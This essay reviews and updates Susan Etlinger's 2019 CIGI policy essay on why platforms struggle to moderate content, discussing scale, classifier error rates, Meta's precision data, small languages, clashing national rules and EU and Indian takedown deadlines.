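# Susan Etlinger's 2019 CIGI essay on why social media platforms are hard to govern

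## What did Etlinger write, and what was she trying to explain?

"What's So Difficult about Social Media Platform Governance?" is a six-page policy essay by Susan Etlinger, a technology analyst from California. It appeared in *Models for Platform Governance* (2019), a collection from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. Etlinger asks why Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, despite their money and technical skill, could not do more to keep disinformation, hate speech and aggression off their services. She attributes this to a combination of the platforms' size, the weaknesses of the technology used to police them, and the economics of companies that have to keep growing. She also offers three ideas for policy.

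Platform governance means the rules, institutions and practices that companies, governments and others use to control what happens on online platforms. The academic article *What is Platform Governance?* uses the term for all the relationships between platform companies, users, advertisers, governments and other political actors. Etlinger focuses mostly on the companies. She never mentions advertisers, which is a little surprising because economics makes up a third of her explanation.

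Content moderation is the work of deciding whether to leave a post up, remove it (a takedown), label it or show it to fewer people. Some scholars now use "moderation" much more broadly. Badouard and Bellon (2025), in *Introduction to the special issue on content moderation on digital platforms*, include the ordering, enhancing and monetising of posts. Etlinger uses the term in the narrow sense, to mean software flagging posts and people reviewing them, nearly always to decide whether a post stays up or is removed.

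### The author and the collection

In 2019 Etlinger was an industry analyst at Altimeter, a division of the consultancy Prophet, and a senior fellow at CIGI, where she worked on AI and big data. According to Prophet, she did independent research, helped large companies assess how AI would affect their business, and helped technology vendors plan their products. If The Org's *Susan Etlinger*, a profile on a website of company org charts, is accurate, she has a degree in rhetoric from Berkeley and has held communications jobs at the Horn Group and Edelman. She later joined Microsoft as Director AI and Innovation. She has since left, and AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) lists her as an independent researcher and adviser who is still with CIGI.

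Some of this background probably shows in the essay. Etlinger writes like someone used to seeing companies up close. She is interested in staffing, process and resources, and more or less takes the platforms' stated ideals at face value.

The collection has an introduction by its editor, Taylor Owen, a public policy scholar at McGill University, and fifteen essays. Their subjects include antitrust law, public funding for news and Facebook's plan for an oversight board, and two essays discuss a "social media council" that would supervise moderation from outside. The series (Owen, Docquir and colleagues, 2019) is dated 29 October 2019 and was timed for a meeting of the International Grand Committee, due to take place in Dublin nine days later. Owen wrote that CIGI would bring a network of scholars to the city to support the committee.

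The committee was an ad hoc group of elected politicians who wanted their countries to cooperate on regulating social media. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The International Grand Committee on Platform Governance*, it began in November 2018, when representatives of eight countries joined a British parliamentary committee to discuss disinformation and privacy. It met again in Ottawa in May 2019.

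In his introduction, Owen rated possible policies by how risky they would be to carry out. He rated transparency for online advertising and fairer taxation as low risk, and attributed the failure to adopt such measures to "a problem of political will, not policy or technical complexity". He rated content moderation as high risk because it was "far more complex" and would need new policy thinking. He says little about why it is more complex, which is roughly the question Etlinger answers.

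The politicians in Dublin mostly addressed the easier problems. The Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, announced in *International Grand Committee meets in Dublin and agrees principles* (2019) that lawmakers from seven countries had signed a declaration calling for full transparency about who pays for online political advertising and how it is targeted. They also called self-regulation insufficient and asked for a dedicated international space to coordinate rules. The agreed principles don't mention moderators, languages or the limits of software, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Etlinger's essay shaped them.

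### The puzzle and her answer

Etlinger starts with the companies' mission statements. Facebook wanted to bring the world closer together, Twitter to let everyone share ideas without barriers, and YouTube to give everyone a voice. She contrasts these goals with a list of harms. People used the platforms to spread misinformation before the Brexit vote and the 2016 US presidential election, to livestream the attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and as a tool for ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. White supremacists regularly used them to spread hate speech. She gives each example a sentence or less because she wants to establish that the problem is real and move on to its cause.

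Etlinger credits social media companies with responding. They had set up or enlarged trust and safety teams, written long community guidelines, and hired contracting firms that employed thousands of moderators, but she writes that "the incidents continue."

Etlinger never directly addresses the cynical explanation that the companies did not care enough, or that caring cost too much. She calls them "woefully unprepared", accusing them of poor foresight rather than bad faith, and later adds that the pressures on them do not excuse inaction. But her overall aim is to explain why companies that are trying would still fail, and anyone who doubts that they were trying will find the essay less satisfying.

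Etlinger's explanation is a series of linked steps spread across the essay, beginning with scale. Facebook alone reported 2.41 billion monthly users in mid-2019, and she argues that communication of this impact and complexity had no precedent in human history. Her paragraph on scale is mostly figures, and she does not state what they imply for moderation, which is that no staff could read everything, so the platforms need software to do most of the sorting.

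Etlinger devotes eleven paragraphs to the software, compared with one to scale and two to economics. She describes the AI programs of 2019 as learning from data and being bad at context and nuance. They flag innocent posts (false positives), which brings protests about censorship, and miss prohibited ones (false negatives), which can bring legal liability. So the companies pass ambiguous posts to human moderators. People don't settle the matter either, because, as Etlinger writes, "One person's protest is another person's riot," and the meaning of an image or a phrase depends a good deal on who is looking at it and where.

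The most important step in Etlinger's argument is that moderation software learns from past decisions, so a ruling on one photograph also sets a precedent for the system. Her example is Facebook's removal in 2016 of a famous photograph from the Vietnam War. The company had to consider both that image and how its software would later treat other images, in dozens of languages and across millions of posts a day. Here the problems of scale and technology make each other worse. A classifier (a program that sorts posts into categories such as allowed and prohibited) trained on a bad decision can repeat it wherever the program runs, whereas a newspaper editor's bad decision affects one page.

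Etlinger places both language and social norms under technology. Language fits there because software needs large amounts of labelled text to become accurate, and small languages have less of it, so both programs and moderators cope worse with a fast-moving event in a dialect that few people speak. Norms fit less well. Etlinger observes that a single worldwide rulebook would make things simpler for the companies but would not suit every country. That would remain true even if the software never made a mistake, because people disagree about what is acceptable. One could argue that norms deserved a place of their own beside the other three factors.

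The last of Etlinger's three factors is economics. The companies' share prices rise and fall with their ability to grow, as measured by engagement (active users, time spent, content shared), and their managers owe a duty to shareholders as well as to society. Etlinger does not say how this changes any particular moderation decision, and economics is the factor she connects least to the other two. A reader could connect it to the problem of scale, since growth brings in more users, countries and languages. Her essay contains all the premises for that argument but does not make it.

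Etlinger claims that each factor alone would be a serious challenge and that "in concert they prove far more complex". She shows how scale and technology add to this complexity, but mostly just asserts that economics does.

### Amplification and jurisdictions

Etlinger writes much less than a reader might expect about algorithmic amplification, the extra reach a post gets because ranking or recommendation software shows it to more people.

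"Extra" needs a point of comparison. The Knight First Amendment Institute has published a working definition that compares a post's reach under the platform's algorithm with its reach under a neutral baseline. X (formerly Twitter) offers a rough baseline, because users can switch between a "For You" feed ranked by an algorithm and a "Following" feed in reverse chronological order. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares the two. The researchers calculate the average rate at which a type of content appears in each feed for each account, then average across accounts so that very active ones do not dominate. A result of 0% means that the content is equally common in both feeds, and a positive figure means that the algorithmic feed shows more of it. Because "For You" also includes posts from accounts that the user does not follow,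 the figure measures the whole effect of switching feeds and cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

Etlinger uses the word "amplify" but never analyses how amplification works. She writes that people used the platforms to "distribute and amplify misinformation", and that trolls and bots will keep gaming the ranking algorithms to push their messages. In this account, the problem comes from outsiders who trick the software. She also notes that the platforms recommend posts to users and depend on engagement, but she does not ask whether software built to raise engagement might give harmful posts extra reach even when nobody games it.

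The idea was not unusual in 2019. Owen, in the introduction to the same volume, lists the amplification of misinformation among the social costs of platforms and writes of technologies "designed around addictive models". Leaving it out also narrows the range of remedies. Better recognition and review are the remedies if the whole difficulty is recognising bad posts, but if part of it is what the platforms promote, a company could reduce harm by changing its ranking, without having to judge every post correctly.

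The essay also covers jurisdiction only briefly, meaning the different legal systems that a global platform has to obey. Etlinger mentions legal dynamics near the start, before she turns to her three factors. She says companies would struggle to meet laws that require them to remove a post within the hour. In the economics passage she refers once to "a complex web of jurisdictions, languages and cultural norms". She doesn't name any statute or any country's rules. A few pages earlier in the collection, by contrast, Pierre François Docquir of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 discusses Germany's Network Enforcement Act and its short deadlines and heavy fines.

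### What the essay rests on

This is a four- or five-page essay, and it would be unfair to judge it as a study. Etlinger does not collect data, compare platforms or test rival explanations. She proposes a secure way for platforms to share data about threats, outside bodies to validate content, and a habit of judging takedowns in context, and she introduces these proposals as "a few ideas that warrant further discussion".

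Etlinger takes the user numbers and mission statements from the companies. Seven of the nine works in her reference list are from news organisations. The other two are research: a computer-science paper on how image-labelling systems can amplify gender bias, and a Data & Society report on "data voids", gaps in search results that manipulators can fill.

She also interviewed two people, and a good part of her argument draws on what they said. Carole Piovesan, a partner and co-founder of INQ Data Law, told her in September 2019 that judging a threat in real time takes local interpreters. Chris Riley, then director of public policy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, spoke to her that August. He argued against a single global set of norms and warned that platforms that share data about threats might break privacy or antitrust law. Both are informed outsiders. Etlinger quotes no moderator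 and nobody she interviewed at Facebook, Twitter or YouTube, so her account of what happens inside the companies is second-hand.

Two of Etlinger's details are not quite right. She writes that Facebook began "as a site to rate women's attractiveness" before it turned into a kind of digital yearbook, but this combines two separate websites. *Ten Years Later, Facebook’s First Users Look Back at Site’s Earliest Days*, a feature by Bernhard and Clarida in Harvard's student newspaper, describes Facemash, which Mark Zuckerberg launched in October of his second year. It showed visitors two student identification photos and had them pick the more attractive person. Thefacebook, which became Facebook, was a student directory that went live on 4 February 2004. Fortune (2025) also treats Facemash as a separate prank site, which the university quickly shut down. Both accounts mention students' photos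 without saying that they were only of women. Facemash did not turn into Facebook, though the fuss over it drew attention to the lack of a campus-wide directory.

The second detail is Etlinger's statement that some people have dubbed content moderation "the worst job in history". She cites a December 2017 Wall Street Journal article by Lauren Weber and Deepa Seetharaman, headlined "The Worst Job in Technology". Her wording does not appear in Fox Business' *The Worst Job in Technology*, a syndicated copy of most of the article, or in Weber and Seetharaman's *The worst job in tech* (2018), a reprint of its opening. The closest phrase there describes the job as "perhaps the most grueling" of the fast-growing ones in technology. She most likely misremembered the headline. Neither slip affects her argument, though both make the story a little more dramatic than the record supports.

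The essay seems to have drawn little published criticism or other response. It is also hard to find a second piece on platforms that Etlinger wrote for CIGI.

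## Why do platforms with AI and thousands of moderators still make so many mistakes?

Platforms make so many mistakes partly because they operate at such a large scale. When Etlinger wrote, Facebook had 2.41 billion monthly users, people sent 500 million tweets a day, and YouTube's audience watched over a billion hours of video a day.

Most of the platforms have grown since 2019. Facebook had 3.07 billion monthly users in December 2023, according to Expanded Ramblings, a website that compiles company statistics. In 2019, just over 2.1 billion people a day used at least one of the main apps owned by Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) puts that figure at 3.64 billion for the third quarter of 2026. YouTube reports over 20 million uploads a day. It has local versions in more than 100 countries, up from the 91 that Etlinger counted,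 though still in 80 languages.

X is the exception, as its daily posts have fallen since 2019. Social Media Today reports that a stock market filing by X's current owner, SpaceX, gives a figure of about 350 million a day. The actual fall may be larger, because SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026) defines daily posts to include activity on the company's chatbot, Grok, and allows for AI-generated posts.

An example with invented figures shows why volumes like these are a problem. Users publish 500 million posts in a day, and 0.1% of them break the rules. A classifier catches 95% of these violations and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable posts.

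| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 475,000 | 25,000 | 500,000 |
| Acceptable | 4,995,000 | 494,505,000 | 499,500,000 |
| Total | 5,470,000 | 494,530,000 | 500,000,000 |

The program misses 25,000 violations and flags about 5 million innocent posts. Fewer than 9% of the posts it flags break the rules, even though it is right about 99% of the time. Acceptable posts outnumber violations by roughly a thousand to one, so a 1% error rate on them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

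The 9% comes from how rare violations are, so it would be the same on a forum with 50,000 posts a day. But on a very large platform, having people check every flagged post is no longer an easy remedy. On the forum, the program would flag about 547 posts a day, and two moderators deciding one post a minute could check them all in under five hours. At 500 million posts a day, the same check would take more than 11,000 people working eight hours each, every day.

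The 0.1% assumed in the example is realistic. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates prevalence, the company's measure of how common violating material is. On Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, prevalence was 0.07–0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity and 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content. When only 0.1% of posts violate the rules, a classifier must wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,000 acceptable posts for nine out of ten of its flags to be right.

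### False positives and false negatives

Etlinger describes the two kinds of error as a trade-off between safety and freedom of speech. The protests and legal liability she mentions mostly harm the company. The errors also harm users, and each kind usually harms different people. A campaigner drawing attention to a human rights violation may have a post removed, for instance, while someone else receives abuse that the platform missed.

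A typical classifier scores each post on how likely it is to break a rule, and the company chooses the score above which it will act. Raising that threshold spares more innocent posts but lets more violations through, and lowering it does the reverse. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, but with any given classifier the company can only trade one kind for the other.

Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that, excluding action against large spam attacks, one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It was removing millions of posts a day at the time. After announcing changes in January 2025, the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off some that made too many mistakes, and relied more on user reports before acting on less severe violations.

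By the end of March, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States. Over the same period, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the increases to more people sharing such material, but said its work on reducing mistakes also contributed to the rise in graphic content. Reducing mistakes therefore left more harmful content up, though on these figures the increase was small. Most other categories barely changed, which suggests that many of the earlier removals had done little to make users safer.

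Meta's figures kept improving. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that by August 2025 mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75%. That December, its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, Meta put it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

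Meta also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted that quarter. This is consistent with one removal in ten being a mistake, because the 0.1% is a share of all posts, most of which were never at risk of removal. The one-in-ten figure is more useful to someone whose post was removed. Nightingale reported in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that there were over 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the quarter, or roughly 570,000 a day across both platforms.

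Precision doesn't count the violations a company missed, and a company can raise it by removing only the most obvious violations. An average can also hide mistakes that mainly affect one group. EFF, a digital rights organisation, welcomed Meta's admission in January 2025 that automated flagging had caused all sorts of errors, and mentioned reports that some of these errors had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content.

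Equally detailed figures for other companies would help. Gillespie, Aufderheide and colleagues (2020), in *Expanding the debate about content moderation*, warned that critics and scholars too often treat Facebook as a stand-in for all platforms, which differ in size, language, technical design and business model. Meta's error rates may be a poor guide to those of a small platform that outsources its moderation.

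### The people who get the hard cases

Etlinger notes that some of the work given to human moderators, who often work for contractors, is harmless and dull, such as labelling places or classifying animals. But moderators who deal with the most extreme material can develop symptoms of post-traumatic stress. She also cites reporting by the journalist Casey Newton that some moderators came to believe the fringe videos and memes they saw repeatedly. This harms the moderators and presumably makes them less accurate, since someone who believes a conspiracy theory is badly placed to judge posts about it.

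Even well-rested reviewers disagree. To estimate its precision, Meta has people label a sample of the posts it acted on. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may review the same post, with a third to break ties. Reviewers' training also affects the results. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in the review process. If so, users may have posted much the same pictures as before while reviewers classified more of them as violations. This supports Etlinger's view that classifying images and language is "essentially subjective", at least at the margins.

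Meta is now moving away from the arrangement she described. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside vendors and give AI more of the work, including repetitive reviews of graphic content. The vendors include firms such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People will still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. The change could spare many people the exposure that Etlinger worried about, but it could also leave the remaining reviewers with a higher proportion of difficult and upsetting cases. The announcement includes no figures on how many reviewers will stay and no details of how the company will look after them.

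### The "Napalm Girl" photograph

Etlinger's main example of a mistake is Facebook's removal in 2016 of a Pulitzer Prize-winning photograph from the Vietnam War. The photo, credited to Nick Ut, shows nine-year-old Kim Phúc naked and screaming in pain as she flees a napalm attack. On 8 September, Aftenposten, Norway's largest newspaper, published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg by Espen Egil Hansen, who refused to take the picture down and accused Facebook of censorship and abuse of power. Facebook agreed that the photo was iconic but argued that it was difficult to allow one picture of a nude child and forbid others. By the next day, it had reinstated the photo.

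Facebook's defence was better than it sounds, because moderators in any country can apply a ban on pictures of naked children within seconds, and few people would want the ban lifted. An exception for historically important photographs requires someone to know the history and decide which wars and newspapers count.

Etlinger uses the removal of the "Napalm Girl" photo to illustrate "the constraints of algorithmic decision making". But she doesn't say whether software or a person removed it, and the company defended the removal by saying it was hard to draw a line. A program that perfectly applied a flat ban on child nudity would have removed the photo too. The same problem affects Meta's precision figures, because the people who label the samples judge each post against the company's policies. Under a rule with no exception for famous news photographs, they would have to count this removal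 as correct.

### Do decisions set precedents for software?

Etlinger's claim that such a removal sets a precedent for the software was right in principle for the classifiers of 2019. Engineers train a classifier on posts that people have labelled as allowed or prohibited, and it picks up whatever patterns separate the two groups. One photograph among millions of examples would hardly change the classifier, but thousands of reviewers labelling every picture of a naked child the same way would. The precedent therefore comes more from the rule reviewers follow than from any single decision.

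Her argument applies less well to language models that work from a written policy. By the spring of 2025, Meta had begun testing models trained on its rulebook, the Community Standards. If a model follows the text, the company can write in an exception for historic news photographs without first collecting thousands of labelled examples. Past decisions still matter, though. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes comparing each new system's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers before letting the system act. If those reviewers share a habit or a blind spot, a model that copies it will do well on the test.

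Etlinger's wider concern is that a mistake in software repeats wherever the software runs. That concern applies no matter how the software was trained. For example, in the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives.

She also writes that bias "tends to become amplified", and cites a study of image recognition, not moderation. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained programs on two collections of labelled photographs. One program identified what was happening in a picture and who was doing it, across 212 activities. The other named the objects in a picture, from a list of 66, and the gender of the person shown. For each activity or object, the researchers compared men's share of the people shown in the training photos with their share in the program's answers for new photos. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training photos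 but only 16% in the program's answers.

When a picture is unclear, a program can improve its odds by guessing whatever usually goes together. If it does this often enough, it probably makes a tendency in the data stronger in its answers. Cooking was an extreme case, but on average the gender imbalance grew by 5 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects. It grew in 46% of the activities and 66% of the objects. Where over 70% of the training photos showed one gender, the average increases were larger, at 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 for objects.

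Zhao and colleagues also reduced the amplification by adjusting the programs' answers as a batch so that the gender ratios stayed close to those in the training data. On the test photos, amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. The adjustment did not remove the bias already in the training photos.

The same thing might happen in moderation. If reviewers had removed too many posts in a certain dialect, a classifier might learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of a violation and remove even more of them. But Etlinger's "tends to" slightly overstates the study's finding, which was only that amplification can happen in image labelling. The researchers were unsure whether other kinds of program would amplify bias more or less.

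### Small languages

A platform can easily look up any public post in its own database. Working out what the post means to the people who read it is much harder, especially for staff who live far away and speak another language. This is why Carole Piovesan, the lawyer Etlinger interviewed, thought local interpreters were necessary. They also need a procedure for agreeing on what a post means and what to do about it. That takes time, and the post can spread in the meantime.

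Piovesan also described a dilemma for companies that lack enough competent interpreters in some places. If a company left those places, people there would lose access to social platforms, widening the gap between those who have access and those who don't. If it stayed, it would be running a service whose conversations it could not properly follow. Etlinger does not resolve the dilemma, but her essay makes clear why hiring more moderators in general would not help much, since they cannot review posts in a dialect that none of them speaks.

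Meta now presents AI as a solution. In March 2026, it announced that its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and can adapt to niche subcultures, regional code words, emoji meanings and fast-changing slang. Its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. If that is right, the newer systems resolve both of Etlinger's complaints about AI, that it is bad at context and that it needs large amounts of labelled data in each language.

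There is fairly good evidence that Etlinger's point about context is out of date. According to Meta, language models had begun to outperform people in some policy areas by the spring of 2025. In Meta's early tests, newer systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its reviewers did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. One system recognised an account takeover from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, which might each look harmless to a human reviewer. Meta also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and mid-2026. Overall precision held steady over that period, which is consistent with a better classifier. The prevalence figures should be compared with some caution, because Meta had announced in March that it would start using AI to measure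 prevalence as well.

These successes are mostly in scams, impersonation and sexual material. Etlinger's hard cases were posts that people describe differently, such as a protest that others call a riot or a breastfeeding photo that others call pornography. A model may well interpret such a post perfectly and still have to choose between those descriptions. Better comprehension removes errors caused by misunderstanding, but it doesn't settle disagreements about the rules.

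There is much less evidence for small languages. Neither of Meta's announcements in March 2026 gives accuracy by language. To illustrate how its systems pick up cultural nuance and slang, Meta describes one that spotted a fake sporting goods shop from its real logo, unusually low prices and suspicious web address, which is useful but has little to do with slang. The samples behind Meta's precision figure include multiple languages, but the company publishes only a single worldwide average for each app. Precision could be very low in a language with few speakers without noticeably changing that average. The remaining 2% would be 86 million people, based on the 4.3 billion internet users that Etlinger counted in 2019.

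Piovesan's dilemma is probably less severe now, because a company no longer has to choose between leaving a region and understanding almost nothing that people there write. But the company still needs people who speak a dialect to check a sample of the software's decisions and find out how often it is wrong. For the smallest languages, these are the same interpreters the company lacked in 2019.

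## Why can't common rules or commercial pressure solve the problem?

Even a program that understood every post would need rules, and countries disagree on what they should be. Etlinger bases her case against a single worldwide rulebook on two objections from Chris Riley of Mozilla. He thought a platform could hardly write one without meeting "the lowest common denominator of every country" in which it operates. He also thought it shouldn't try, because doing so would promote cultural hegemony, the dominance of one society's values over all others.

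"Lowest common denominator" could mean banning whatever any country bans, or banning only what every country bans. Suppose one country bans Holocaust denial, another bans insulting the king, and a third bans neither. A platform that wants a single rulebook and no legal trouble has to ban both, so people in the third country lose freedoms that their own laws give them. Under the looser version, the platform allows both and breaks the law in two of the countries. Riley probably meant the stricter version, but his point about hegemony applies to either.

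Etlinger's conclusion is milder than Riley's words might suggest. She thinks countries should keep trying to agree on governance structures, as long as these are flexible enough to allow for differences in language, culture, access and economics. This is sensible, but she doesn't say which rules should be flexible and which should stay fixed. A structure that accommodates every government's norms will also allow censorship by governments that favor it.

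### Whose rules?

Joan Donovan, a Harvard researcher on media manipulation, makes a much more definite proposal in the same collection. Until the world has a global strategy, she wants platforms to default to the law of the country that is strictest on hate speech, and she names Germany. She was writing about white supremacist violence after a gunman killed 22 people at a Walmart in El Paso in August 2019. A manifesto he allegedly wrote had spread from 8chan, an anonymous forum, to other message boards and social media. Her proposal would close a gap left by country-by-country rules, since a post that is legal where someone uploads it can inspire an attack somewhere else.

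American platforms could voluntarily adopt the strictest hate speech law, since the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. But people could disagree about which law is strictest. India's penal code, for example, criminalises content intended to outrage religious feelings, and its supporters could call that a hate speech law stricter than Germany's. Donovan presumably wants the strictest law among countries whose laws she trusts, which again raises the question of who chooses.

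Owen, the collection's editor, argues that countries should set their own speech rules and learn from each other's experiments, but he also thinks that no single state can change the platform economy alone. His introduction includes a table of 14 policies, sorted by how far countries need to act together and how risky each policy would be. Content moderation is the only one he marks as both nationally led and high in regulatory risk.

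The Canadian political scientist Blayne Haggart (2019) argues in *Global platform governance and the internet-governance impossibility theorem* that the world can fully have any two of democracy, national sovereignty and uniform global platform rules, but not all three. He adapts this trilemma from the economist Dani Rodrik. Uniform rules leave national parliaments with nothing to decide, and they could be democratic only if the rule-makers answered to a global electorate, which doesn't exist. Facebook's plan for an oversight board kept global rules but gave up democratic accountability, because the people subject to the board's decisions would have no say in choosing its members. A British plan for an online safety regulator answerable to Parliament gave up uniformity to keep democracy and sovereignty.

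Haggart prefers to give up uniformity too, but without cutting countries off from each other. Each democracy would regulate platforms as its voters wished, and a limited set of international rules would manage the points where national systems meet. He suggests asking whether to break up the companies by country, so that Facebook Canada would be independent of Facebook Europe. This is close to the flexibility Etlinger wanted, but with a clearer test of legitimacy, which is whether an accountable government made the rule. The test works badly when an elected government uses speech rules against its opponents, since voters need to hear those opponents to hold the government to account. Haggart concedes that democracies can dominate people, but he doesn't develop the point far.

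The political scientist Daniel Drezner (2022), in *Why Global Platform Governance is a Sham*, doubts that governments will agree on anything substantial. In his simple bargaining game, two governments would both gain from having the same rule, but each would prefer its own because changing a country's rules is costly. They have something to bargain over only if the gains from a common rule exceed the costs of adjusting to it. Electrical sockets don't meet this condition, because a universal plug would help travellers but not enough for any country to replace its wiring.

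Drezner thinks governments also disagree about regulating speech, even the United States and the European Union. The US Constitution protects many kinds of speech that other countries regulate, and no other country has copied Section 230, the 1996 law that gives American platforms broad immunity for what their users post. China differs even more, and its definition of harmful content includes "smearing national heroes and martyrs". He expected token global agreements without enforcement, and no substantive global governance for a generation.

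Platforms can handle some of this disagreement by blocking a post in one place and leaving it up elsewhere. According to *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a report by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), a company that receives a European removal order may block the post only within the EU if it doesn't break the company's own rules. This is roughly the kind of interface between national systems that Haggart had in mind. It does little to solve Donovan's problem, because people in Texas may still read a manifesto that is blocked in the EU.

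### Removal within the hour

Etlinger claims that platforms would find it "difficult, if not impossible" to obey laws that require them to remove content within an hour. The EU had been considering such a law for terrorist content since 2018, and adopted it as Regulation 2021/784. Experience since then offers a fairly direct test of her claim.

Under the European Union's regulation, a public authority, in most countries a police or intelligence agency, decides that a post it has found meets the legal definition of terrorist content. It sends the company a removal order with its reasons and the exact web address. The company has one hour from receipt to remove the post or block it throughout the EU. If this is the company's first order from that authority, the authority must explain the procedure at least 12 hours before sending it, except in an emergency. If a technical failure outside the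 company's control or an obvious error in the order prevents compliance, the hour doesn't start until the company can comply.

Companies mostly meet the one-hour deadline. WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), a study for a Dutch government research centre, found that the Dutch authority issued about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025. Companies met the deadline for almost all of them, and the authority imposed no fines. In Germany, companies carried out 243 of the 245 orders for 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Transparency Report* (2026), though the regulator doesn't say how many they carried out within the hour. Officials told FRA that companies across the EU had generally kept to the rule, with delays of 15 minutes to a couple of days in a few cases.

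So Etlinger was wrong about compliance, at least for this kind of law. She was right that interpretation takes time, but under the regulation officials do that work before the platform's deadline starts running. WODC found that the main delay in the Netherlands comes before an order goes out, while officials assess the post and check with the police that removing it won't spoil an investigation. The Dutch authority drops about three-quarters of the posts flagged to it because they fall in a grey area or have already disappeared. The remaining posts are easier to judge, so the high compliance rate is weak evidence of how well a platform could judge the grey-area posts in an hour.

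It is also unclear whether the companies judge the posts themselves, since they can meet a one-hour deadline by trusting the authority. Some told FRA that they take a post down first and review it afterwards. Experts at some large companies said they try to assess it first, but often have to remove it before their questions are answered. Smaller companies have even less reason to argue because they fear fines.

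The authorities sometimes get removal orders wrong. In Germany, heise's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026) reports that all six objections to orders in 2025 succeeded. That is a small share of the 245 orders, but it leaves out any wrong orders that nobody contested. The Dutch evaluators found no sign of systematic over-removal, but nobody had appealed against a Dutch order, so no court had checked how the authority applies the definition. FRA found that nobody in the EU had yet challenged an order in court. It suggests letting companies with a well-founded doubt about an order contest it before removing the post.

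FRA concludes that Muslims and Arabic speakers face a higher risk of losing legitimate posts. It reports that about 84% of the orders sent through Europol's shared system up to March 2025 targeted jihadist material, and about 13% targeted right-wing extremist material. Officials find Arabic posts hard to assess because a word's meaning can depend heavily on dialect and context. Etlinger's point about context therefore applies to police officers too.

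An order to remove one post is very different from a duty to find such posts. The European Union's regulation requires companies to take preventive measures only after an authority has decided that their service is exposed to terrorist content, for example because they have received two final removal orders within a year. Even then, the companies choose the measures, and they do not have to monitor everything or use automated tools.

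Most removals in Germany happen without a one-hour order. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, companies there took down 10,562 items in 2025 through preventive measures. Users complained about 42 of these removals and got seven posts back. The federal police also sent companies worldwide 29,792 non-binding requests to remove terrorist and other criminal content, and companies removed the material in 93% of cases. These requests had no one-hour limit, and the police normally waited two working days before checking whether suspected terrorist content was gone. "Impossible" would be a much better description of a law that gave platforms an hour from the moment of posting to find and judge every such item themselves.

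India's recent experience is less reassuring than Europe's. In February 2026 the government cut the time platforms have to obey an official removal order from 36 hours to three, the German broadcaster DW reported. Platforms now have two hours, down from 24, to act on a user's complaint about a deepfake or an intimate image shared without consent (TelecomLive, *Just two hours*, 2026). The same amendments expanded platforms' duties to detect content proactively (Hogan Lovells, *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, 2026).

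India's three-hour deadline is longer than the EU's one-hour deadline, but the Indian rule covers far more content. Indian authorities can use it against content that is illegal under any Indian law, including laws on public order, whereas the EU regulation covers a defined class of terrorist material and exempts journalism, art and research. By late 2026 the Indian rules were before the courts. LiveLaw (2026), a legal news site, reported that the Delhi High Court had issued notice on the site's petition to restore two Instagram videos about Supreme Court proceedings. Sinha (2026), in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, describes a second petition, filed on 25 November by an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing. It challenges the requirement to block content automatically and alleges that Meta's systems suppress lawful political speech.

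A week after that petition, the ministry advised platforms to show affected users the government notices behind a takedown. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) notes that the advice leaves out a separate class of blocking orders. The claims in the petitions are still only allegations, but India is also the hard case for Haggart's test because a democratically elected government made the rule and that government's main opponents say it is silencing them.

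### Shareholders and the feed

If governments can't agree on rules, commercial pressure is unlikely to make companies behave better. Etlinger sees it mostly pushing them to behave worse, because investors reward growth in engagement and managers owe duties to shareholders.

Her conclusion that this leads to poor moderation also depends on the premise that removing harmful posts reduces engagement. For posts that break the rules, this is doubtful. Meta estimates that violent and graphic content makes up about 0.2% of what people view on Facebook. If the company removed all of it, and users looked at nothing else instead, it would lose about one view in 500. The cost of reviewers and users' annoyance at wrongful removals probably matter more. The premise is more plausible for nasty or misleading posts that the rules allow, which that figure doesn't include.

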